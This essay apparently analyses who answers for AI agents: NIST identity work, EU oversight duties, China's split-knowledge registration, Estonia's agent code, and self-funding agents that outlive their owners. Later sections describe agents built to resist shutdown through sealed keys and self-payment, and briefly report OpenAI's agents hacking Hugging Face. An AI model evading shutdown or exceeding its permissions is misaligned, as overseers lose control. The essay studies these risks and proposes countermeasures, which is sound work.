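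One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can assign people to risky actions instead of to agents. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests on its own, including password resets, and a designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This focuses human attention on the requests where mistakes would do the most harm, but someone still has to decide which requests belong in which group and whether to keep the agent at all.

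### What NIST asked

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked companies and researchers how to put such advice into practice. They asked how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, so that a human could authorise its actions, and how to trace an action back to a human approval that nobody could later deny. They also asked what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should last longer than a single task.

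These questions cover how to link an agent to a human, but not who should answer for the agent after that human has left. One of the standards under consideration, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, could help with part of that problem because it lets a company create, change and remove accounts across many systems. A company could use it to cut off an orphaned agent everywhere, but only after someone noticed that the agent was orphaned.

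NIST limited the project to agents that companies and other organisations use, because these organisations have more control over those agents and can see more of what they do. It left out agents from untrusted outside sources, though it may later cover public-facing agents and those of private individuals. The project would therefore cover Dana's invoice agent, but not an unknown customer's shopping assistant that visited her employer's website.

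Later in February, NIST also announced a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative. Comments on the identity paper closed on 2 April. NIST plans to produce a practice guide from this work, with example systems that it would build in its laboratory from commercial products. Such a guide can make a good arrangement easier to copy, but it doesn't oblige a company to name anyone responsible for an agent.

### The EU's duty to assign overseers

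The EU's AI Act requires human overseers only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, so a department's shared mailbox wouldn't be enough. The duty lasts as long as the deployer uses the system. If the only overseer changes jobs, the deployer has to find another.

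Paying suppliers isn't on the high-risk list, so Dana's employer wouldn't have to assign anyone to her agent under this rule unless the agent also did something on the list.

An overseer's job is also narrower than a sponsor's. She has to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong and be able to override or stop it. The Act doesn't make her responsible for deciding whether the company still needs the system, and the company keeps the legal duty to arrange oversight.

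The duty to assign an overseer under Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Until December 2027, Article 26 doesn't require a company to assign an overseer to an agent that screens job applicants, although EU data protection law already restricts fully automated hiring decisions.

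The Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, where providers must enter their contact details and describe what each system is for. A rejected job applicant could use it to find the company that supplied the hiring software, but not the employee who was supposed to oversee it.

### China's split between names and agents

On 26 June 2026, China's market regulator published the country's first national standard for connecting AI agents. According to a state television report cited in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), the standard has seven parts, which range from overall architecture to identity codes and tools. The regulator wants a single framework for managing the identities of all agents, and hopes that common components will make agents cheaper to develop and quicker to launch.

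A shop can use an identity code to identify an agent without learning who owns it. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national system that would connect each registered agent to a verified person or organisation while hiding the owner's name from the businesses the agent deals with. They call the method split-knowledge binding.

Suppose a trader named Wei wants to register an agent that sells second-hand phones. She starts with an app from the State Information Center, a public body under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. The ministry checks her identity, including her face, and sends the Center a reference number, say 7391, without her name. Any other organisation would receive a different number for Wei, so the Center can't use 7391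 to track her across other services.

The Center then registers the agent's public key, which others can use to check the agent's signatures, and issues a digital certificate. The certificate confirms that a verified person is responsible for the agent, but does not contain Wei's name or the number 7391. When a marketplace requires accountability, the agent uses the certificate to produce a new proof for each request, which the marketplace keeps.

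| Party | What it holds | What it can't learn from its own records |
|---|---|---|
| The marketplace | The agent's identifier and a record of its requests | Who owns the agent |
| State Information Center | The agent's identifier and the number 7391 | Wei's name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The number 7391 and Wei's name | Which agents Wei has |

If the agent takes a buyer's money and sends nothing, the buyer can't look up Wei and has to persuade the authorities to investigate. They order the Center to reveal the number behind the agent and then order the ministry to reveal whose number it is, so only the investigating authority can connect the agent to Wei.

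The record doesn't always show exactly which software acted. Wei needs only one identity check but must register each new agent separately. However, an agent can start helpers that share its keys and its connection to the system. If one of those helpers cheats the buyer, the proofs lead to Wei but don't show which helper did it.

The system checks organisations against the national data on registered companies and other bodies, instead of using the police ministry's check. If Dana's employer used it, investigators could trace the invoice agent to the company. They would then have to ask the company who was in charge, and the answer would depend on the company's own records.

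He and colleagues described the system as built and due for public launch between July and September 2026. They wrote before the launch, so they report no results from public use. If government rules on data allow it, they promise to publish more later, including how often the authorities trace an agent. Registration was voluntary under the law at the time.

All this comes from people who have a stake in the system because they helped build it or work for institutions involved in it. They are frank about its weaknesses, and their account is good evidence of the intended design, but not of how willingly officials will hand over the two halves.

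### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's original plan was broader than its current one. In the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, Prime Minister Kristen Michal says people must be able to tell who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. He also says an owner should be able to limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or spending up to a fixed amount, instead of giving it access to everything. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) describes a scheme for the agents of people, companies and organisations.

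An Estonian plan would extend the country's existing arrangements for identity and delegated authority to AI agents without making them legal persons, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, rejected the suggestion in some headlines that Estonia was about to give AI legal rights.

By late October, the plan was much smaller. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays a report by the public broadcaster ERR, says that at first only individuals would be able to register agents, and only one each. The government would see how this worked before going further. A shared register would link the "agent code" to its owner, so authorities could check whom an agent was acting for.

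Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, said people already let agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy flights with their credit cards. She said the code would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name and would not give agents identities of their own. That is a more modest aim than the "digital identities for AI agents" announced in June.

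The smaller scheme leaves out the agents most exposed to staff changes. In September, Vahtras (2026) had argued in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* for closing the "accountability gap" in business, but under the October draft Dana's employer couldn't register its invoice agent. NIST instead started with organisations' own agents, because organisations have more control over them.

A limit of one agent per person also makes it harder to keep each agent's permissions narrow. Dana might want one agent at home to read her email and another to pay her bills. If she could register only one, she would have to leave the other unregistered or give both jobs to the same agent. If one agent did both jobs, an email with planted instructions would reach an agent that could spend her money.

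#### Cybernetica's objections

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent the government 11 pages of comments. The company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said registration alone wouldn't make an agent secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as people can with an Estonian ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID.

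Ansper worries that people will give broad powers to an agent with weaker protection. Suppose Dana's bank accepts both her ID card and her registered agent. A thief who can't defeat the card could steal the agent's credentials instead and use them to take Dana's money. The payment would carry a valid agent code, and the register would correctly show that the agent was Dana's.

Cybernetica's technology underlies Smart-ID, so the company could benefit if the government demanded stronger security, but the objection is still sound. A register can help a bank identify an agent's owner, but the bank needs other controls to check that the real agent is calling and that the owner allowed the payment.

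Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, reports that Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November to amend the Public Information Act and let people register an agent code. No ministry had approved the draft by the October deadline; only the State Chancellery had. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The bill needs parliament's approval, so the code is still a proposal.

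### Who could misuse the link

The simplest public register would let anyone look up an agent and see its owner's name. A buyer cheated by Wei's agent could find her in a minute, but so could anyone else. An agent's activity can reveal its owner's debts, illnesses or political interests, and a shop that knew Wei owned the agent could use that information to charge her more.

Publishing names would create a security problem too. If a public register listed the head of accounts payable as the person responsible for a payment agent, a thief would know whom to impersonate or deceive. An easy compromise for companies is that the public record could name the company, which is usually public information already, and the company could keep the employee's name in its own records.

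Private individuals have no company name to use in place of their own, so the main compromise for them is a pseudonym that can be traced to them only through legal process. Under China's design, a marketplace can't sell or leak Wei's name because it never receives it. The State Information Center holds the agent records and the ministry's service holds the names, so a thief who broke into only one of them couldn't match names to agents.

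Pseudonyms give only limited privacy. Wei's agent uses the same identifier everywhere, so shops could combine their records to build a profile of it. If the agent books appointments for one household, its behaviour may reveal whose it is. The Center can also see which agents share an owner, even without knowing the owner's name. He et al. acknowledge that a separate reference for each agent would prevent this, but it would make it harder to trace or cut off all of one person's agents.

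#### Two agencies in one state

Splitting the record protects Wei from the government only if the two bodies can refuse improper requests independently. Suppose each would wrongly grant 10% of them. If their decisions are unrelated, an improper trace succeeds in

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of cases. If both bodies obey whenever the same senior official gives the order, the figure is still 10%, and the second body adds no protection.

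He and colleagues accept this objection. Both bodies belong to the same state, and an authority that can compel both faces no technical barrier to tracing. The law is supposed to restrict tracing to serious crimes, but a future government could extend it to minor offences. The split does ensure that a trace takes two requests and can leave two sets of records.

The government could instead use cryptography to divide the power to open a pseudonym among five institutions, so that any three would have to cooperate and a single official couldn't get round the rule. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but they raise practical objections. The institutions would have to manage secret keys for a whole country, a legitimate investigation could stall if fewer than three were available, and the state would probably appoint all five anyway. They also say that China would have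 had to rebuild its national identity service.

People could also hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, as they can with the EU's digital identity wallet. This would give Wei more protection against the state. But if the authorities have no other way to identify an owner, a dishonest one can refuse to reveal anything.

#### Checking the people who search

Under China's design, neither agency would tell Wei that someone had traced her agent. It would also be hard for anyone else to check whether the trace was proper. The Center can log that it disclosed number 7391, and the ministry can log that it looked up the name, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs. An inspector with access to both could detect abuse, but could also identify owners.

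Estonia has a data tracker that shows people which state bodies have looked at their data. If it covered an Estonian agent register, an owner could eventually find out that an official had looked her up without good reason. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the tracker covers 22 databases and that a bill would extend it to about 300, including those of the police. People under surveillance would hear about it only after the proceedings had ended. Justice and digital affairs minister Liisa Pakosta says the tracker has already helped to uncover several cases of misuse.

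In China's system, the Center can also cut off a person's agents without knowing her name, and services that check their credentials will then reject their next request. The Center is supposed to do this only when an authorised government agency formally asks. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't settle which agencies may ask or how an owner could appeal. For someone who depends on agents for her income, having them cut off by mistake could do more harm than being identified by mistake.

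He and colleagues say a government should hold the power to open pseudonyms only where private companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and courts credibly restrain the authorities. Otherwise, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". They don't say whether China meets these conditions, which leaves the main question about their system open, since nearly all of Wei's protection against the state depends on the courts and officials.

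#### Whether victims need a name

He and colleagues argue that some way to trace owners is unavoidable. No safeguard prevents every harm, and monitoring an anonymous agent, however closely, doesn't identify anyone to sue. Giving the agent a bad reputation doesn't compensate its victims.

This is persuasive for large losses, but less so for small ones. A marketplace could hold the buyer's money until the phone arrives and refund him if it doesn't, without learning who Wei is. It could also require a deposit from her agent. The authorities need her name when the harm is greater than the money set aside, or when they want to stop her from doing it again.

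A platform that can't learn owners' names also has more trouble keeping repeat offenders out. If the marketplace bans Wei's agent, she can register another, and the marketplace won't be able to tell that it's hers. The Center could block her, but only after a government request. Hiding owners from businesses therefore makes the system more dependent on the state to deal with bad owners.

### People who do not register

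Registers work best for owners who are willing to be identified. Fraudsters have a reason not to register, and neither China's voluntary system nor Estonia's proposed code would by itself stop an unregistered agent from running.

The pressure to register has to come from the services that agents use. Suppose 1,000 of a million agents are fraudulent, and 90% of honest owners register their agents but only 10% of fraudsters do.

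| | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 899,100 | 99,900 |
| Fraudulent agents | 100 | 900 |
| Share that are fraudulent | 0.01% | 0.9% |

An unregistered agent is about 80 times as likely to be fraudulent as a registered one, so registration is useful information. But a service that refused every unregistered agent would turn away 111 honest ones for each fraudulent one. A bank might accept that ratio for large payments, while a shop that only shows prices probably wouldn't.

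Few agents identify themselves at present. Based on Arkose Labs' figures, a shop that insisted on a verified identity would lose nearly all of its legitimate agent traffic. Owners, in turn, have little reason to register their agents until shops require it. A government could break this deadlock by requiring registration for its own online services first, because it controls what those services accept.

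#### Agents that pass as people

The easiest way for an agent to avoid a register is to impersonate its owner by using the owner's login. This undermines the Estonian code's main purpose, which is to separate Dana's actions from her agent's, because the code works only if the agent presents it. Parliament could make presenting the code compulsory, but to enforce the rule, investigators would first have to notice that an apparent human was an agent.

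Stronger login checks can help if they require a person to be present for important actions, but they would also block some legitimate uses, such as an agent paying a bill overnight. A bank that wants people to stop sharing their passwords has to give agents a permitted way to access accounts, with limits that owners find usable.

#### Owners in name only

A fraudster can also use money or threats to get someone else to pass the identity check, then register the agent in that person's name. Every later trace correctly leads to that person, who may have no money and know nothing about the agent. Some researchers expect a black market in verified owners, because earlier real-name schemes have produced one.

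China's design makes using stand-ins cheap because one identity check covers any number of agents. If a stand-in charges €200 and registers 1,000 agents, each agent costs the fraudster 20 cents. Under Estonia's limit of one agent per person, 1,000 agents would require 1,000 stand-ins and cost €200,000. The limit that would inconvenience Dana at home would therefore also hinder large-scale fraud. A government could get some of this protection by allowing several agents per person and repeating the identity check when someone registers an unusual number.

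#### Agents from abroad

An agent from another country may have a genuine identity that local services can't verify. He and colleagues note that agent identities issued in China wouldn't automatically be valid in Europe, and that countries would need agreements to recognise each other's agents. They predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, so agents will divide into separate groups depending on whether their country has strong courts.

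If a foreign agent cheated Dana's employer, the agent's registration would be of little use unless the two governments cooperated. The company could still refuse to deal with agents it can't trace, or demand payment before it ships anything. These ordinary precautions against strangers work whether or not the stranger is registered.

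## Agents whose owner is dead or cannot be found

When an agent inside a company loses its owner, the company can still reassign it or switch it off. An agent that pays for its own computing may have no company to do either, which makes it the hardest case for the rule that every agent should have a responsible human.

Suppose a programmer named Tomas builds an agent that translates documents. Customers pay it in cryptocurrency. It spends some of the money on renting the computers it runs on, and Tomas keeps the rest. He tells nobody about the agent, and it keeps translating after he dies.

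Tomas's agent is a simple version of the self-sovereign agents that Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. Such an agent needn't misbehave, and Tomas's may do honest work while having nobody who can stop it. Agents can also misbehave without being self-sovereign, and Dean Ball gives an example in *Hyperdimensional*. When OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, the model was still running on OpenAI's computers, and somebody there could have shut it down.

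### How an agent can outlive its owner

A public blockchain is a shared record that thousands of independent computers keep and check. Money on it sits at an address, and anyone who has that address's private key, a long secret number, can spend it. A bank would want to know who owned the agent's account, and would probably freeze it if it learned that the owner had died. The blockchain checks only the key, which doesn't expire, so an agent that has the key can keep spending after its owner dies.

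A blockchain can also store smart contracts, which are programs that even their author can't change unless they built in a way to do it. The language model normally runs elsewhere, on rented machines. In some online markets, anyone can rent out spare computers for cryptocurrency or hire them without a central company's approval. Some of these machines have a sealed area inside the processor. If the agent creates its key there, it can use the key to sign payments, but neither the machine's owner nor Tomas can read it.

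Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, call an agent's combined resistance to shutdown "infrastructural hardness" and treat it as a matter of degree. The same agent would be easy to stop on an ordinary cloud server, because the cloud company could close the account.

An agent also has to cover its bills. Qu and colleagues say that it funds itself when

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*ₘ + *C*ₜ + *C*ₛ + *C*ₚ + *C*ᵣ

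where *E*[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period and the costs are for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. If Tomas's agent earns €40 a day and spends €24, its savings grow by €16 a day once he is no longer there to collect them. If its customers leave, it lives on those savings and stops when they run out. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, add that anyone could revive a bankrupt agent decades later by sending it money. That would also require somebody to have kept a working copy of its software.

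Death is only one way for an agent to lose its owner.

| What happens to Tomas | Who could answer for the agent? | Who could control it? |
|---|---|---|
| He dies | Perhaps his estate or heirs | His heirs, if he left them a way in |
| He loses the key that lets him manage it | Tomas | Perhaps nobody |
| He abandons it | Tomas, if anyone can identify him | Tomas, but he doesn't |

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, call the two problems in this table an "accountability gap", where nobody can identify a responsible party, and an "incapacitation gap", where the responsible party can't change or stop the system. Their main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering,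 but the contracts kept working.

Tornado Cash, which is not an AI agent, has no bills of its own. Its users pay the network's fee each time they use it, so it can stay on the blockchain indefinitely. Tomas's agent, by contrast, has to find someone willing to sell it computing power every day.

### What happened in Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to build agents that pay their own costs. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a market for sealed computing, launched it in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) draws on 17,214 posts that the original agent made on X between January and April 2025, payments traced on the blockchain, and interviews with the core developers.

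Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble, and was supposed to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create "offspring" with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the rules required the agent to shut itself down.

The agents issued coins and created offspring. The second generation had two agents, the third had six, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its coin had a total market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

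Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, the $114,000 would pay for 13 years of operation with no further income. Spore.fun's costs may have been much higher, and a cryptocurrency wallet can lose most of its value in a week. Even so, an agent that has had one windfall may not need to be good at earning money.

The agents also relied heavily on people. Their money came from speculators. Automated traders bought up new coins the moment they appeared, so the developers twice changed how the agents launched their offspring. The agents depended on X for publicity, and X could suspend their accounts. Hu and Rong report that the developers could end any agent at will with a "kill switch".

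In their two 2026 papers, however, they write that even the original developers cannot terminate the agents. The earlier account is probably more reliable, because it draws on interviews with the developers and Hu and Rong cite it as their source on Spore.fun in the later paper. The 2026 descriptions may reflect the designers' aims.

Spore.fun therefore shows that an agent can hold money and pay for computing for several months, but its developers were alive and still repairing the system, so it doesn't show that an agent can outlive its owner. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods. They relied partly on a 2025 benchmark in which agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects, and models have improved a great deal since. Tomas's agent is still hypothetical, but earning money is becoming less of an obstacle.

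### End it, free it or pass it on

Hu and Fangting use design fiction, which means writing a document from an imagined future to see what might go wrong. Their document is a draft technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035. They consider three outcomes for an agent whose owner has died: somebody ends it, it goes free, or somebody inherits it.

They reject ending the agent because the infrastructure has no off switch for the heirs to use. But that is because of how the builder set up the agent. Tomas could have programmed his to stop unless he renewed it every year, and then his family would not have had to do anything.

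Letting the agent run without an owner would keep its customers happy for a while, but nobody would check the translations or notice if they got worse. The agent could also change through contact with strangers. In Spore.fun, an agent stored every message it received and drew on them when it wrote, so internet trolls got it to repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times. An owner could have removed those messages from its memory.

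The fictional standard requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir, whom the owner can change at any time. Once proof of the owner's death is accepted, the heir has a limited period to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership. The same process applies if the owner loses access, or if the owner is an online organisation whose members have stopped voting.

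An Ethereum proposal, ERC-7878, already describes wills for digital tokens. Agents are harder to bequeath because they keep doing business while the family sorts out the estate. Tomas's agent might accept 200 new jobs before his sister learns it exists.

A court might already recognise her right to the agent's money, but the standard would give her control of the agent itself. It would work best for people like Tomas, who meant no harm but never made a plan.

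The standard would also need a reliable way to establish that someone had died, because a false report could take an agent away from a living owner. Hu and Fangting propose requiring several independent witnesses and a waiting period in which the owner can object. They admit that each such fix brings back the registrars and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. They also leave open whether an heir could refuse an agent, and what would happen to one that nobody would accept. Builders could ignore the standard, since compliance is voluntary on an open blockchain. Hu and Fangting's main objection is that a register can list a nominal owner while nobody actually answers for the agent.

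### The comparison with stray and wild animals

Hu and Fangting call ownerless agents "feral", like domestic animals that have gone wild. Who pays for an animal's damage depends partly on how the law classifies the animal. The owner of a domestic animal is responsible for the harm it does, while a wild animal belongs to nobody until someone captures it. Legislators choose how to treat animals in between. The United States, for example, protects its mustangs but tries to eradicate its feral pigs. Laws against abandoning animals discourage owners from creating more strays.

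Like a free-ranging cat, an agent can do harm without malfunctioning. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States through normal hunting. Tomas's agent might similarly keep accepting confidential documents long after its security software had gone out of date.

It also suggests some remedies. A government could make it an offence to abandon an agent, though that wouldn't help when an owner dies. The government could also let anyone who regained control of an ownerless agent keep it and its wallet, if they took responsibility for it from then on.

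But an agent is harder to catch than a dog. Someone who finds the machine running Tomas's agent may still be unable to get at its key, and another copy may be running elsewhere.

The deeper difference, according to Hu and Fangting, is that the state can kill a dangerous animal as a last resort but has no equivalent on a blockchain that nobody can change. This is slightly overstated. They themselves describe how Ethereum's users stopped a contract that had gone wrong in 2016 by splitting off a new version of the entire network, though many users opposed the split. A last resort therefore exists, but it is too disruptive to use against one translation agent.

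In another respect, an ownerless animal is harder to deal with than an ownerless agent, because a feral cat finds its own food, while an agent has to buy computing from people who can refuse to sell it.

### A legal status for the agent itself

If nobody inherits the agent, a court may have no defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers two familiar ways to provide one. An owner has rights over the agent, including the right to sell or destroy it. A guardian has duties towards it and manages its affairs, as human guardians do for New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. Neither arrangement works without a human sponsor, so the paper proposes giving the agent some legal status of its own, which would let people it harms sue it directly.

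This wouldn't have to make the agent a person in the ordinary sense. The argument is that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An agent could own money and be sued without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

The model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the claim, even when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If Tomas's agent mistranslated the dose on a prescription and a patient fell ill, a court could likewise order the agent's funds to be paid to the patient.

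However, a ship has to come into port, where officials can board it, while the key to the agent's wallet may be inside a sealed chip in an unknown country. Hu and Rong therefore object that legal personhood gives the authorities somebody to address but no control of the running system. They are right about control, but a judgment against the agent could still help the patient, who could show it to companies that hold the agent's money or sell it services.

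The wallet may also contain too little to compensate victims. One proposal would require agents to have capital or insurance before they start trading. The precedent is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with, which also capped the owner's liability. If an agent with a €10,000 fund causes €100,000 of harm, its victims are left €90,000 short. Insurance could cover more, but an insurer would probably want to know who was looking after the agent.

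Such a cap could also shield the people who profit from an agent. A developer might declare an agent independent, leave it with a small fund and keep collecting its earnings. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which agents share their income with their developer, and expect these to appear before fully independent agents because the income gives developers a reason to build them. An agent with no declared owner may therefore still benefit somebody. To prevent abuse, courts could first pursue anyone who controls the agent or takes money from it, and rely on the agent's own status only as a last resort.

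Even if a court penalises an agent, a copy could carry on under a new identity, much as some companies close to escape their debts and reopen under another name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests permanent identifiers and a probationary period for new agents, but these measures would apply only to registered agents.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an alternative, the "A-corp", a legal entity run by AIs but owned by publicly identified humans. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and an action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the entity's digital certificate. A change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. If Tomas had put his agent in an A-corp, his sister could presumably have inherited it as she would a share in a family firm, and the patient would have known whom to sue.

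The human owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Hu and Rong reply that this could make them a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for people who take the blame for a system they don't control. A legislature could reduce that risk by refusing to register any agent that its owner can't switch off. But Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, and an A-corp doesn't help if the owner dies before setting one up.

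### What others can do when there is no owner

Even if nobody is responsible for Tomas's agent, other businesses have to deal with it. Qu and colleagues note that an agent tied to one host stops when the host shuts it down, however much money the agent has. Ball thinks the cost of computing is the only limit on copying that is inherent in AI, and that humans will have to create most of the others.

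Tornado Cash shows that refusing service can work. Hu and Rong cite research finding that sanctions sharply reduced the volume of money passing through it because the companies between it and its users complied. The contracts stayed on the blockchain. Hu and Fangting expect a similar outcome for feral agents, and describe it as quarantine instead of culling. Websites could stop listing an agent, and issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) could freeze its funds.

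The choice of measure affects how soon the agent stops. Suppose exchanges and online marketplaces turn Tomas's agent away and its income halves to €20 a day. It still spends €24 a day, so it loses €4 a day and could run for another 500 days on its €2,000 in savings. If the stablecoin issuer also froze the savings, the agent could not pay its full bill on the first day.

Refusal works less well when it depends on hosts. A host using sealed hardware can't see what its machines are running, so somebody would have to work out which customer was the agent. And if 95% of hosts refused the agent, the other 5% could keep it running, perhaps at a higher price. Refusal works better where a few large companies control something the agent needs, as with stablecoins, major exchanges and the most capable closed models. An agent that runs on an openly available model and keeps its money in a cryptocurrency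 without an issuer would be harder to stop.

These companies can also mistake an owner who is ill or travelling for one who has died, so they should give notice and offer a way to appeal before freezing anything permanently. A freeze doesn't compensate anybody either, unless a court can order the money to be paid out.

Hosts could prevent many of these cases while the owner is still alive. A cloud company could ask Tomas for a second contact and have him renew the agent once a year. If neither person replied within a month, it would suspend the agent without needing proof of death, and keep a copy in case someone claimed it. Ordinary cloud companies could introduce this now, but the open computing markets probably wouldn't, since many of their customers chose them to avoid such checks.
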